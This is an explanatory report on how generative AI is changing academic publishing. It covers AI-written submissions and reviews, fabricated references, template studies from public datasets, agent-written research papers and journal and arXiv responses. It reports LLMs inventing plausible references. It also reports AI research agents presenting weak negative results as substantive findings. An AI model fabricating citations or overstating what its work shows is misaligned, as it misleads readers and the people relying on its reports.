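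To find out whether universities' reward systems were driving the surge, the editors needed to know which schools reward publication most. Schools don't announce this, so the editors inferred it from how schools responded to a ranking. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they published in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Some schools then published much more in those journals, presumably because they cared about the ranking.

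The editors compared each school's yearly output in the listed journals from 1990 to 2004 with its output from 2005 to 2020. They labelled schools with an above-median increase "responders", and paired 48 of them with 48 other schools that had published about as much before 2005. Then they tested whether submissions to *Organization Science* grew more from the responders than from the schools paired with them after ChatGPT's release. The labels use only data up to 2020, so ChatGPT can't have affected them.

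Submissions grew more at the responders, the schools that had chased the ranking, by about 1.2 extra manuscripts a year per school. None of the increase was in papers with little or no AI writing. This suggests that they adopted AI writing faster, or used it to submit more.

This finding is weaker evidence for the editors' larger claim, that incentives encourage heavy reliance on AI and so help flood the journal with poor papers. More than half of the extra manuscripts scored between 15 and 30 percent, and papers in that range did at least as well with editors as human-written ones. Papers above 70 percent account for less than 0.2 of the 1.2 extra manuscripts. When the editors left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the effect on papers above 70 percent halved and was no longer distinguishable from chance. Judging by the sample sizes, they had removed only four of the 96 schools.

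The label may also capture something other than incentives. A school that has been hiring ambitious researchers since 2005 would publish more in good journals and submit more papers even if it never counted publications. The editors call their measure noisy, and they write in a follow-up essay in Organization Science, *More Versus Better, Part III*, that "the analysis is not perfect". The test moderately supports the idea that schools with more publication pressure adopted AI writing faster, but it provides very little evidence about who submits the worst papers.

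Pierce nevertheless puts the responsibility on institutions. In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*, he says it is hard to blame junior scholars for choosing quantity if that is what their employers reward. He wants universities to judge people on their best few contributions, but admits that many public universities count publications to avoid biased judgements.

### AI writing in the reviews

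More than 30 percent of recent reviews at *Organization Science* show some AI writing, and the share of reviews that are 30 to 70 percent AI-written is growing fastest. When the editors compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's usual habits, fully AI-written reviews were about as long as human ones, at roughly 1,100 words, but 2.4 standard deviations harder to read. That makes more work for editors and authors, who have to figure out what the reviewer wants.

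AI-written reviews also paid more attention to theory and less to data than human reviews did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation each. Paying less attention to data could let flaws through, since problems with a sample or measurement can undermine a paper's conclusions however good its theory is. The editors found no clear difference in how much the two kinds of review discussed clarity, contribution or statistical methods. Reviews with scores above 70 percent were more alike than human reviews in their mix of topics.

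The editors measured attention by counting words, though, and their list for theory includes *framework*, *mechanism* and *construct*. If a chatbot uses those words often, its reviews would appear to focus on theory even when they discuss data. Someone would have to read a sample of the reviews to find out how much of the shift is real.

The AI-written reviews had no significant effect on whether editors rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues estimated that a fully AI-written set of reviews would raise the rejection rate by three to five percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They think editors probably ignore these reviews and rely on the human ones or their own judgement.

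Thiel finds this explanation charitable to the editors. She sees the result as a mild argument for official AI reviewing, because if reviews secretly written with AI do no damage, a system that the journal trained and ran openly might do considerably better. But if the editors are right, AI reviews are harmless only because nobody uses them, and that wouldn't justify commissioning more. The journal could find out by comparing how often editors follow the recommendations in AI-written and human-written reviews, and whether papers improve after each kind.

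Thiel has three proposals. A journal could train an AI "co-editor" on its published articles and its editors' priorities, and let authors discuss their submissions with it. Authors could also use it before submitting, and human editors would then invite the promising papers. Reviewers could use it to test their thinking on theory and literature, which would free them to examine the methods. She hopes such a system would recognise good ideas in unfamiliar prose. But a model trained on the journal's past articles would also learn the preferences that, in her view, exclude outsiders.

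### Submissions at other journals

The closest comparison is Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, which analysed 46,500 abstracts sent to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research from 2021 to 2024. Their detector found AI-generated text in 23 percent of abstracts from 2024 and in 4.8 percent of reviewers' comments. Papers with AI text were substantially more likely to be rejected before review, as at *Organization Science*, so the pattern isn't limited to management research. It held wherever the authors worked. The share of abstracts with AI text ranged from 12 percent at one journal to 33 percent at another.

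Journals in other fields also report growth, and at two of them it was much steeper than at *Organization Science*:

- JPART, a public administration journal, received 45 to 50 manuscripts a month when its current editors took over in autumn 2023, and 119 in April 2026.
- *The Journal of Asian Studies* went from about 350 a year to nearly 800 in 2025, according to its editor in Digital Humanities Now's *The Journal of Asian Studies and AI* (2026).
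- The American Journal of Political Science had a smaller increase, 19 percent between its 2025 and 2026 mid-year reports. One scholar sent it six manuscripts in four months.

Editors who see a surge in submissions are more likely to publish their numbers, so these examples may not be typical. Figures for a whole submission platform largely avoid that problem. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News*, reports that journals using ScholarOne, the system he manages, received 33 percent more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The previous year's growth was 17 percent.

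Growth was fastest, at 81 percent, among journals that had received fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025. The largest journals grew by 20 percent. Dahl says people might be sending low-effort AI papers to the journals least able to screen them, or researchers in growing fields might be finding new places to publish. Part of the gap may also be a statistical artefact, because journals chosen for having few submissions in one year will include some that had an unusually slow year, and those tend to recover.

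Dahl treats desk rejections as a rough guide to quality. On his platform they rose 72 percent from 2022 to 2025, while total decisions rose 43 percent. Either worse papers or stricter editors could explain this. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a record of an editors' panel, the editor Albert says he now rejects unsuitable papers more quickly and may lose some good ones. He can't tell whether AI is behind the incoherent papers he sees. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, is more certain. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), she says AI makes articles sound better while "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

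Economics may be an exception. The Substack writer paulgp looked for a surge in economics papers in four sources, and only SSRN showed a clear increase in working papers. SSRN's stock of economics and finance papers had been growing by about 5 percent a year and recently grew by about 10 percent, so authors are adding roughly twice as many papers a year as before. But paulgp had to piece these totals together from a few archived web pages and considers SSRN the least reliable of the four sources.

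## Fabricated references, template studies and papers written by AI agents

Few editors check whether every cited paper exists, or how many associations a team tested before finding the one it reports. Fabricated references and selective reporting have become more common as LLMs and ready-made software have made papers quicker to produce. AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, can now write a whole paper without anyone examining the work.

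### Why LLMs invent references

An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or word fragment. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that training a model to do this favours plausible text over accurate text, and that later training can worsen this by rewarding a confident answer over "I don't know". References are especially easy to imitate because they follow a strict pattern. A model trained on thousands of surgery papers can combine a real surgeon's name, a likely title, a suitable journal and a recent year into a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

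In an early test that the same paper cites, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of the references it supplied and GPT-4 fabricated 18 percent. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covers ten commercial models and 69,557 references. The models gave no references in 3,030 answers when nobody asked for them, so the fabrication starts when an author asks for a citation. The share of correct references rose from 16.5 to 95.6 percent when three or more models agreed on a reference, probably because different models produce the same real references but different fake ones.

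An author can catch a fabricated reference by searching for its title, which takes about a minute. But biomedical papers average around 50 references, and an author in a hurry may not search for any of them.

### How common fabricated references are

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published the best-known audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined 2.5 million biomedical papers, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software looked up each reference's identifying number and compared the record it found with the cited paper. If the two didn't match, the software searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated only if none of them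 listed it. Out of 97.1 million references, the team found 4,046 fakes in 2,810 papers.

News reports quote two sets of rates from this audit, in different units. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, the team's announcement, shows that "57 per 10,000" is the number of fake references per 10,000 papers and "one in 277" is the share of papers with at least one fake reference.

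| Period | Papers with a fake reference | The same, per 10,000 papers | Fake references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 22 | 51 by the end of the year |
| January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36 | 57 |

In early 2026, papers with fake references had an average of 1.6 each. Such papers were about ten times as common as in 2023, and fake references were more than 12 times as common.

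These rates are probably far too low. According to Practical Neurology, the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers. The team estimated that about 91 percent of the references it flagged were fabricated, but did not estimate how many fabricated references it missed. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could detect an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier, perhaps because an LLM made the number up or a publisher's software attached the wrong one.

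Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used titles instead of identifiers to check 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched two large databases for the titles, used an LLM to remove items such as websites, and looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar. Some references have always failed such searches because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured the failure rate before LLMs and counted only the excess above it as hallucinated.

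| Source | Share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for one month in PubMed Central alone is twice the number that Topaz's team found in just over three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 across all four sources for 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued.

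Zhao and colleagues' method can't show which references are fake, and the excess would include real works if authors had started citing more sources that are hard to find. LLM users do seem to cite books and little-known works slightly more often. The method could also miss fakes that other authors had copied, because they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. The true number is probably much closer to their estimate than to the *Lancet* audit's.

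The steep rise began in mid-2024 in both studies. Topaz's team suggests that papers written with early chatbots took that long to get through journals. That delay can't explain the same timing on preprint servers, where papers appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors had begun using AI search tools and research assistants, which supply references along with their answers. LLM use also correlates with hallucinated references, both across arXiv's subfields (0.44) and across individual papers.

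Machine learning researchers have published fabricated references too, though they should know this failure best. Zhao and colleagues cite reports by GPTZero of more than 50 hallucinated references in papers for ICLR 2026 and 100 in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine learning conference. They also cite a study by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe that found about 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences. These counts don't show what share of papers is affected, but the NeurIPS papers had all passed peer review.

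### What a fabricated reference shows

A fabricated reference shows that the authors didn't read the work they cited and that no one checked the citation. It doesn't show that they made up their data, because a doctor who ran a careful trial might still have asked a chatbot for one more citation for the introduction.

Opinions differ about when journals should retract papers with fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz says in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that he would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on the fabricated references. About 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or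 two, and he thinks many of those were honest mistakes by people who trusted an AI tool.

Topaz's rule is fairer to authors, but a fake reference is still a reason to read the rest of a paper more carefully. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2 percent of their references were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators don't systematically check references, so they presumably rejected these manuscripts for other reasons.

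The harm depends on what the reference supports. In a review article, the references are the evidence, and Topaz's team found that reviews had a fabrication rate 57 percent higher than other papers. In one 2025 article on surgical techniques for diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references were fake. The fake references used the names of real urologists and plausible recent dates, so even a specialist could have missed them. A surgeon relying on that article would have had much less evidence than it appeared to offer.

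Most fabricated references get past the existing checks. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of the ones submitted to arXiv pass moderation. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with the versions later published in journals and found that 85 percent of the hallucinated references remained. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98 percent of the affected papers. Some fabricated references now have entries on Google Scholar because real papers cite them, so an author who looks one up might think it is real.

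Papers with untraceable references tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, but had largely caught up by 2025. This fits the fear that LLMs help careless newcomers publish more, though newcomers' output also has more room to grow, and few of the affected papers look like junk. The number of papers with a small share of untraceable references grew much faster than the number with mostly untraceable ones.

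Software could catch most invented titles before review by searching databases for them. Citations of real papers that don't support the claim are much harder to catch. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate and biased citations are the bigger problem and that fabricated ones are the "tip of the iceberg". Inaccurate citations are also an older problem. Earlier reviews cited by the *Lancet* team found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journals.

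### Template studies

Every two years, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews, examines and tests around 10,000 people. Anyone can download the results, and free software will fetch and prepare them. A researcher can choose a possible cause, such as vitamin D, and a condition, such as depression, and run a standard regression to see whether they are associated. To write another paper, the researcher only has to choose a different pair from the more than 700 variables in the latest survey.

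In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers of this kind using typical title words, such as *NHANES*, *association* and *cross-sectional*, then read the papers and kept those that linked a single factor to a condition. They found 341 from January 2014 to 9 October 2024. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in about the last nine months of the period searched.

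Each paper may use correct data and a valid test. The problem is running many tests and reporting them one at a time. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce an association at least that strong less than one time in 20. If someone tested depression against 700 unrelated factors, about 35 would still come out significant. A team that reported all 700 tests would have to correct for their number, but a reader who sees only one of the 35 results in a paper has no way of knowing about the other tests.

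Suchak and colleagues tested how much this matters for depression, the most popular condition, with 28 papers. They treated the papers as 28 tests in one study and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. It ranks *m* results from the smallest *p*-value to the largest and finds the last rank *k* at which

*p* ≤ 0.05 × *k* / [*m* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*)].

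Results up to that rank remain significant. With *m* = 28, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. Muscle mass, which one paper linked to depression with *p* = 0.008, tied for 14th place and would have needed a *p*-value of about 0.007. Of the 28 associations, 13 remained significant.

That doesn't prove the 15 are false. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that the right number of tests is debatable, because no one knows how many the authors tried. If many attempts went unpublished, 28 is too low and the correction is too lenient. Passing the correction doesn't prove a finding is true either, because a very small *p*-value can come from a third factor that affects both variables.

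Some authors also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, ten left out years that were available. Two of them linked it to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, though NHANES had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. There can be good reasons to leave years out, but without an explanation readers can't rule out that the authors tried several periods and chose the one that gave the result they wanted.

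Other authors repeated existing studies. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 411 NHANES papers that tested the same factor and condition as another paper, with only small changes such as different survey years. The number of these redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers published within a year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease.

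Repetition can make a weak finding look well established. Maupin and colleagues found three papers that used data from the NHANES survey and linked low vitamin D to depression. A more thorough analysis of the same survey found no link after adjusting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them, and the thorough one had two. A doctor who judged the evidence by the number of papers would reach the wrong conclusion.

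### How much of the surge comes from LLMs

The growth of template studies started before ChatGPT. Suchak and colleagues' totals imply 11 papers in 2021, 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in most of 2024. The count had already tripled by the end of 2022, when hardly any published paper could have involved ChatGPT, and it then kept growing at about the same pace. LLMs therefore didn't start the growth, but they may have kept it going when it would otherwise have slowed.

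A follow-up, *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026), used the trend from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many papers would use each of 36 health datasets. For nine of them, including NHANES and UK Biobank, the number of papers far exceeded the forecast, and the papers showed signs of a template, such as increasingly similar titles. Together, these nine datasets accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, about 11,600 more than expected. The number of papers using CDC WONDER, a US public health database, rose 17-fold in three years, and the share with *trends* in the title rose from 20 to 69 percent.

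The surges look more like a study template spreading from one dataset to the next, with LLMs making it quicker to follow, than the effect of LLMs alone. Researchers using other datasets have the same chatbots, yet the number of papers using the median dataset grew only 1.2-fold, and papers using the Cancer Genome Atlas, which is also easy to download, fell by a fifth. The surges also began at different times: NHANES in 2023, a database of drug side effects in 2024 and CDC WONDER in 2025.

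Paper mills may be responsible for much of the spread of template studies. In Suchak and colleagues' sample, 292 of the 316 papers from 2021 to 2024 had a lead affiliation in China, compared with two of the 25 before that. But growth in papers using CDC WONDER was concentrated in Pakistan, and growth in those using TriNetX, a database of hospital records, was concentrated in the United States, so demand for easy papers isn't confined to one country. Spick and colleagues say outsiders can't tell a mill's papers from those of many individuals using LLMs on their own.

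LLMs could help people produce duplicate papers. Maupin and colleagues had GPT and Gemini models rewrite three published NHANES papers to avoid plagiarism checks, and changed the survey years and the numbers. Each fake took about two hours, including corrections by hand. All three passed iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that publishers use. The experiment shows how someone could produce duplicates with an LLM, but it didn't measure how often this happens.

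The 11,600 extra papers aren't all worthless either. Spick and colleagues didn't read them individually, and some of the growth had good reasons, such as new data from UK Biobank. They are most concerned about drug safety. The side-effect database collects voluntary reports, so it can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. Papers that mine it for associations could scare patients away from a safe drug or make a risky one look harmless.

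Detecting a template study takes judgement, because software has no missing title to search for, as it does with a fake reference. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, lists these warning signs: formulaic titles, implausibly large effects, no advance registration of the analysis and no correction for multiple tests. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that PLOS and Frontiers stopped considering studies based only on NHANES. This policy should save reviewers' time, but it also excludes careful work, such as the analysis that explained away the vitamin D result, unless the authors add other research.

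### Papers by AI agents

An AI agent can carry out a whole research project. The user gives it a question, a budget and a computer, and it searches the literature, designs experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper.

Papers written by AI agents have passed peer review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. The company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system for blind review at an ICLR 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper produced by Intology's system Zochi for its main proceedings. People helped prepare that manuscript and respond to the reviewers.

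An acceptance is weak evidence of ability if no one knows how many papers the developer submitted. Suppose a poor paper has a one in ten chance of being accepted. A developer who submits ten such papers has a 65 percent chance of at least one acceptance, and can announce it without mentioning the rejections. Sakana's count of one in three is more informative because it includes the failures, but three papers is a very small sample.

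Kirgis and colleagues therefore had an AI agent work on questions that human researchers had already studied. They took the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that LLMs adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI use and additional computing power to answer each question. It couldn't look up the answers because they weren't yet public. The original authors, who were best placed to judge the agent's papers, then graded them as conference reviewers would.

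The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature searches, hundreds of experiments and repairs to failing computers. Most of the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected technical errors to stop the agents. The reviewers also found a few minor results interesting. But the agents' judgement was poor. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that none could, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their AI credit unspent.

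The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again with better experiments.

The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. That could have lowered the scores, but it doesn't explain failures that anyone could verify, such as exceeding the page limit. Two questions are too few to estimate a general success rate. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, so they don't seem specific to one model.

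Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid experiments or misreported data. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, but that evidence was often weak because they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. Their final papers presented the negative results as substantive findings, although the experiments were too small to support that. They also cited far fewer works than the human-written papers: 16 against 52 in the papers on personas, and 36 against 69 in those on detecting changes in data.

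Someone who reads only the finished paper can't see how quickly an agent gave up on its more ambitious ideas. Detectors and disclosure statements reveal little about who chose the experiments, so it is hard to estimate how many agent-written papers journals receive. The most reliable check is for an expert to examine the code and data as well as the text. Kirgis and colleagues say this check takes days per paper, while an agent can produce the next paper with almost no human work.

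## Overloaded peer review and the rules meant to relieve it

Most reviewers are unpaid, so a journal that receives a third more manuscripts can't recruit a third more reviewers by raising wages. Its editors have to ask their usual reviewers more often, or ask people who know the subject less well. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2025; published in *PLOS Biology* in February 2026), Bergstrom and Gross use a mathematical model to argue that this overload reinforces itself, because overworked or less qualified reviewers make more mistakes, which encourages more authors to take a chance on submitting.

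### Why unreliable reviews attract submissions

Suppose a selective journal has room for 20 of the 100 papers that a field produces. If its reviewers never made mistakes, an author who knew that her paper was the 40th best would send it elsewhere. If reviewers often misjudge papers, hers might get in. When a place in the journal is valuable enough, she and others like her submit. The reviewers then have more to read and misjudge more papers.

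In the model, *v* is the extra reward for publishing in the selective journal, and *c* is the cost of submitting, including the delay caused by a rejection. The journal's capacity, *k*, is the share of the field's papers it can publish. Review noise is the typical size of the random error in a reviewer's score.

Rank the authors from 0 to 1 by how good each believes her own paper to be, and call an author's rank *q* and her chance of acceptance *a*(*q*). The marginal author, *q̂*, is the least confident one who still submits. She expects to gain exactly what she spends:

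*v* · *a*(*q̂*) = *c*.

The journal also fills its pages, so the acceptance chances of everyone who submits must add up to its capacity:

∫ *a*(*q*) d*q* = *k*, taken from *q̂* to 1.

If *v* is ten times *c* instead of five, the marginal author submits with a 10 percent chance of acceptance instead of 20. To find how many authors submit, both equations have to hold at once. Bergstrom and Gross draw graphs for a journal with *k* = 0.2, whose authors judge their own papers with an error as large as the real spread in quality. Solving the equations for that journal gives these numbers, where a noise of 1 means that reviewers' errors are as large as the spread in quality and 2 means that they are twice as large:

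| *v*/*c* | Review noise | Marginal author's chance | Submissions per 100 papers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 55 | 37% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 74 | 27% |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 66 | 31% |
| 10 | 2 | 10% | 90 | 22% |

The journal publishes 20 papers in every row. Doubling the relative reward adds 19 submissions if reviewers stay as accurate as before. If the extra work also makes them less accurate, the number rises further, towards 90. In principle it could rise until every author submits every paper, but Bergstrom and Gross think this is unlikely under reasonable assumptions.

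The loop also prolongs the effects of a temporary surge in submissions. Reviewers are still overstretched when the surge ends, so their judgements stay noisy for a while, which keeps encouraging researchers to submit papers that are unlikely to be accepted. Bergstrom and Gross suggest this could be why reviewers' behaviour did not return to normal soon after the COVID-19 pandemic.

The least certain step in Bergstrom and Gross's argument is that more work makes reviews less accurate. They infer this from how editors choose reviewers and don't measure it. Most of the studies they cite show that reviewers turn down more invitations than they used to, which is a sign of strain but doesn't show that the remaining reviewers judge papers less accurately.

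### Rejected papers come back

When the model has only one selective journal, a rejected author publishes elsewhere. In a second version, several equally good journals share the same reviewers, and an author can try each in turn. Adding journals then increases the amount of reviewing, because different reviewers assess a rejected paper each time the author resubmits it.

If authors knew exactly how good their papers were and never ran out of journals, only those with the best papers would submit, and they would keep submitting until a journal accepted. The weakest of these papers would have a *c*/*v* chance of acceptance each time, so it would need five attempts on average when *v*/*c* is 5, and ten when it is 10. Since every submitted paper would eventually get in, reviewing would only keep out other papers by making the process too burdensome for their authors to submit. Real authors are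 less sure how good their papers are and learn something from each rejection, but they learn less when reviews are noisy, so they keep resubmitting for longer.

Desk rejection should help, but editors use it less often than would be best for the field. In the model, when a journal has its own reviewers, authors, readers and reviewers all do better if an editor removes the weakest papers first, provided that the editor's quick judgement is reasonably accurate. However, journals usually share reviewers. An editor who sends out a doubtful paper gets the whole benefit of a second opinion, while the review takes up reviewer time that the field's other journals also need.

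### What LLMs change

Bergstrom and Gross did not include LLMs in their model, so applying it to LLMs is an inference. LLMs act mainly through *c* and *k* rather than through faster writing, because an author has already written the paper by the time she chooses a journal, and the hours she spent on it don't affect whether submitting it is worthwhile.

LLMs lower *c* by doing the work of each new attempt. When a journal returns a paper, its author can have an LLM reformat it, shorten the abstract and write a new cover letter the same day. But *c* also includes months of waiting, which an LLM can't shorten. Where waiting makes up most of *c*, *c* will fall only a little.

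They lower *k* because authors write more papers and the journal has no more pages. If a field goes from 100 papers to 200 and the journal still publishes 20, *k* falls from 0.2 to 0.1. With review noise held at 1, the equations give these numbers of submissions to the selective journal:

| | 100 papers written | 200 papers written |
|---|---|---|
| *v*/*c* = 5 | 55 | 62 |
| *v*/*c* = 10 (cost of submitting halved) | 74 | 94 |

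Doubling the number of papers alone adds only 13 percent to this journal's submissions, because stiffer competition discourages more authors. Halving the effort of submitting adds about 35 percent, and the two together add about 70 percent. Submissions to *Organization Science* rose by roughly 40 percent, more than extra papers alone would produce in this example. Either submitting has become easier there, or authors haven't yet realised how much harder it is to get accepted.

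The example assumes that the extra papers are as good as the old ones. It also leaves out the other journals, where the papers that skip the selective journal still need reviewers. Dahl reports that growth on the ScholarOne platform was fastest at the journals with the fewest submissions. This loosely fits the pattern, though a small journal isn't necessarily unselective.

LLMs may also weaken desk rejection, because editors can now infer less about a paper from polished prose. They would then either make more mistakes or send more papers to reviewers. AI might do some of the reviewing that journals can't find people to do, if its judgements are good enough.

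### Charging authors to submit

Most other remedies try to change authors' behaviour, and a submission fee does so by raising *c*. Suppose *v* is 10 and *c* is 1. A fee of 1 doubles the cost of submitting, so the marginal author needs a 20 percent chance of acceptance instead of 10 percent, and submissions fall from 74 to 55. A fee paid only on acceptance would have to be 5 to deter the same authors, because they probably won't have to pay it. Authors would then pay a total of 100 for the 20 published papers, compared with 55 under the submission fee.

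A professor who pays a fee from a grant may hardly notice it, while a researcher without a grant pays it herself. Bergstrom and Gross warn that fees tend to select authors at wealthy institutions, who don't always have the best papers. Journals could require more paperwork instead, but that would delay results, and LLMs are good at completing it.

A journal that raises its fees alone also risks losing its strongest authors. Bergstrom and Gross conjecture that these authors would leave because they would do well even in a crowded competition elsewhere, while weaker authors would come for the better odds. They don't prove this, but if they are right, journals need to introduce fees together, and competing publishers have little reason to do so.

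Journals could spend the money on reviewers. Paying them would let editors recruit more good reviewers as submissions rise, which would keep reviews accurate and break the loop. Bergstrom and Gross cite recent experiments in which modest payments sped up peer review, at least in the short run. But people who now review out of duty may start to compare the payment with what their time is worth, and decline. Journals can also reduce the amount of reviewing needed. Editors could judge revised papers themselves instead of sending them back to reviewers, and a journal that rejects a paper could pass the reviews to the next journal.

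### arXiv's cap

arXiv has no peer reviewers, but its volunteer moderators face the same problem, and it chose to limit numbers instead of charging. Since 1 October 2026, nobody can submit more than two new papers in a calendar month. A limit of three active submissions at a time, in force since 2024, still applies. theHigherGeometer (2026), who summarised the terms on a social network for mathematicians, notes that the monthly limit covers all subjects together and that papers submitted by a co-author don't count towards it. Rejected papers do count. 闻乐 gives the reason, which is that moderators spend time on a paper whether or not they accept it. Revised versions of papers already on arXiv fall under a separate and looser limit.

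Moderators could already restrict people who submitted far too often, but they did so case by case. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, other authors' papers could wait days or weeks. September's 40,363 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests to arXiv's staff and moderators for help, more than one for every five papers. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out a reasonable submission rate for authors who use AI.

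In terms of Bergstrom and Gross's model, the cap raises *c* only for people who reach it. Someone with one paper a month is unaffected, while someone with ten has to choose two, and every weak paper she sends takes the place of a better one. Authors usually know which of their papers are weakest, so a cap uses that knowledge without asking moderators to read all ten.

Avasthi objects to letting volunteers' hours limit scientific output, and sees the cap as part of a pattern in which supporters of open science, anxious about AI, keep adding filters until they have unintentionally recreated a journal. Some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were good explanations for their output. A researcher who runs many automated analyses may well have more than two sound results a month, but the cap restricts her in the same way as someone who splits one study into five papers.

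A researcher with colleagues can get around the monthly submission limit. telescoper expects large collaborations to have different co-authors take turns submitting. A group of ten can still send 20 papers a month, while a researcher who works alone can send two.

In October, the cap's first month, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, 4 percent more than in September. This is only weak evidence against the cap. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rise was only about 1 percent. Submissions had also been growing by about 40 percent a year, or nearly 3 percent a month, and they vary with conference deadlines and university terms. arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect, so authors had no time to plan around it.

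Even an effective cap might barely change the total number of submissions. If 500 people had each been submitting six papers a month, limiting them to two would remove 2,000 papers a month, about 5 percent of September's submissions. Two months of ordinary growth would replace them. The cap would still help moderators if those 2,000 were among the worst papers. Better tests than the total would be the share of papers that moderators reject, how long good papers wait, and how many authors submit exactly two a month. A rise in papers sent by first-time submitters on behalf of prolific co-authors would suggest evasion.

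Funders can write tighter caps because they know who is applying. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced a limit of six applications a year for each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. An application with several principal investigators counts toward each one's limit, so colleagues can't avoid the cap by taking turns submitting joint applications. Bergstrom and Gross's reasoning also applies naturally to grant competitions, since they adapted their equations from a model of how researchers compete for grants.

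### A one-year ban for unchecked text

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who post LLM output without checking it. Dietterich's announcement, which 404 Media quotes, requires "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check, such as references to works that don't exist or a leftover chatbot remark telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich argues that if authors didn't check what the LLM wrote, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

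He also said that after the ban, authors would have to get their papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, depending on the offence. It typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

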